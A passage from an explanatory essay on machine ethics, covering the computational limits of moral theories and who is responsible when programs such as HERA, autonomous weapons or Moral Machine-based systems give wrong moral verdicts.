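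A programmer can avoid the unnecessary push by discarding forbidden plans first and using approximation only to choose among the rest. This works well if violations are quick to check, as with a list of banned actions. It works less well for the doctrine of double effect, because checking a plan against it can itself take exponential time.

The impossibility result concerns only exact answers in the worst case, so its force is limited. An act can be permissible without being the best one available, and people manage to act decently without examining every possible plan. Complexity is also no obstacle in Switch, where there are only two acts to compare. Stenseke himself recommends aiming for the best result that the available time, memory and knowledge allow.

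He also uses the results to argue that a moral theory meant to guide an agent should set only problems that the agent can solve. Many utilitarians already say that their principle defines what makes an act right and is not a procedure for choosing one. The complexity results give them a precise reason for this distinction. The results therefore help clarify the theory, even though they limit the programs that could apply it.

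### Who answers for a verdict

When a person gives a wrong moral verdict, others can ask that person for reasons, blame them or demand compensation, but with a program it may be unclear whom to ask or blame. Purves and colleagues attribute the best-known version of this worry to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He argued that if an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, nobody can fairly be held responsible, not even the programmer or the commander, so using such weapons is wrong.

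The gap is smaller for the programs that reason about trolley cases. If HERA permits a push, anyone can trace the verdict to an equation that somebody wrote. The programmer may not have realised what the equation implied, but that isn't always an excuse. A programmer who never tested the software on Footbridge before releasing it is much like Halpern's careless doctor. Other people share the responsibility, such as the company that chose double effect and the operator who used the program on cases it wasn't designed for.

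A verdict is harder to trace to anyone when it comes from a system trained on millions of answers. No visitor to the Moral Machine website chose the average weights, and none agreed to answer for a death. But the developers chose to use the average and decided which features to record, and they remain responsible for those choices even though many people supplied the answers.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so a useful one should be able to recognise when people blame it and respond appropriately. This could be a good way to correct a robot, but it would not compensate anyone, and the victim's family would still need a person or an institution to answer them.

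Stenseke points out that when an agent with limited computing power does harm, we may not be able to tell whether it acted wrongly or lacked the time or knowledge to do better. If a robot on a tunnel rescue runs out of time and chooses a poor plan, it may have done as well as it could. But people decided how long it had to search, which shortcuts it used and whether to send it in, and they can be blamed for those decisions in the ordinary way.

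Legislators often write laws vaguely on purpose, and courts decide what they mean as new cases arise. A defendant who thinks a court has applied a law unjustly can appeal. Most of these programs have no such safeguard. A program applies its rule to an unforeseen case without anyone arguing for or against the result, so the people it affects need someone with the authority to overturn its decision and change the rule.
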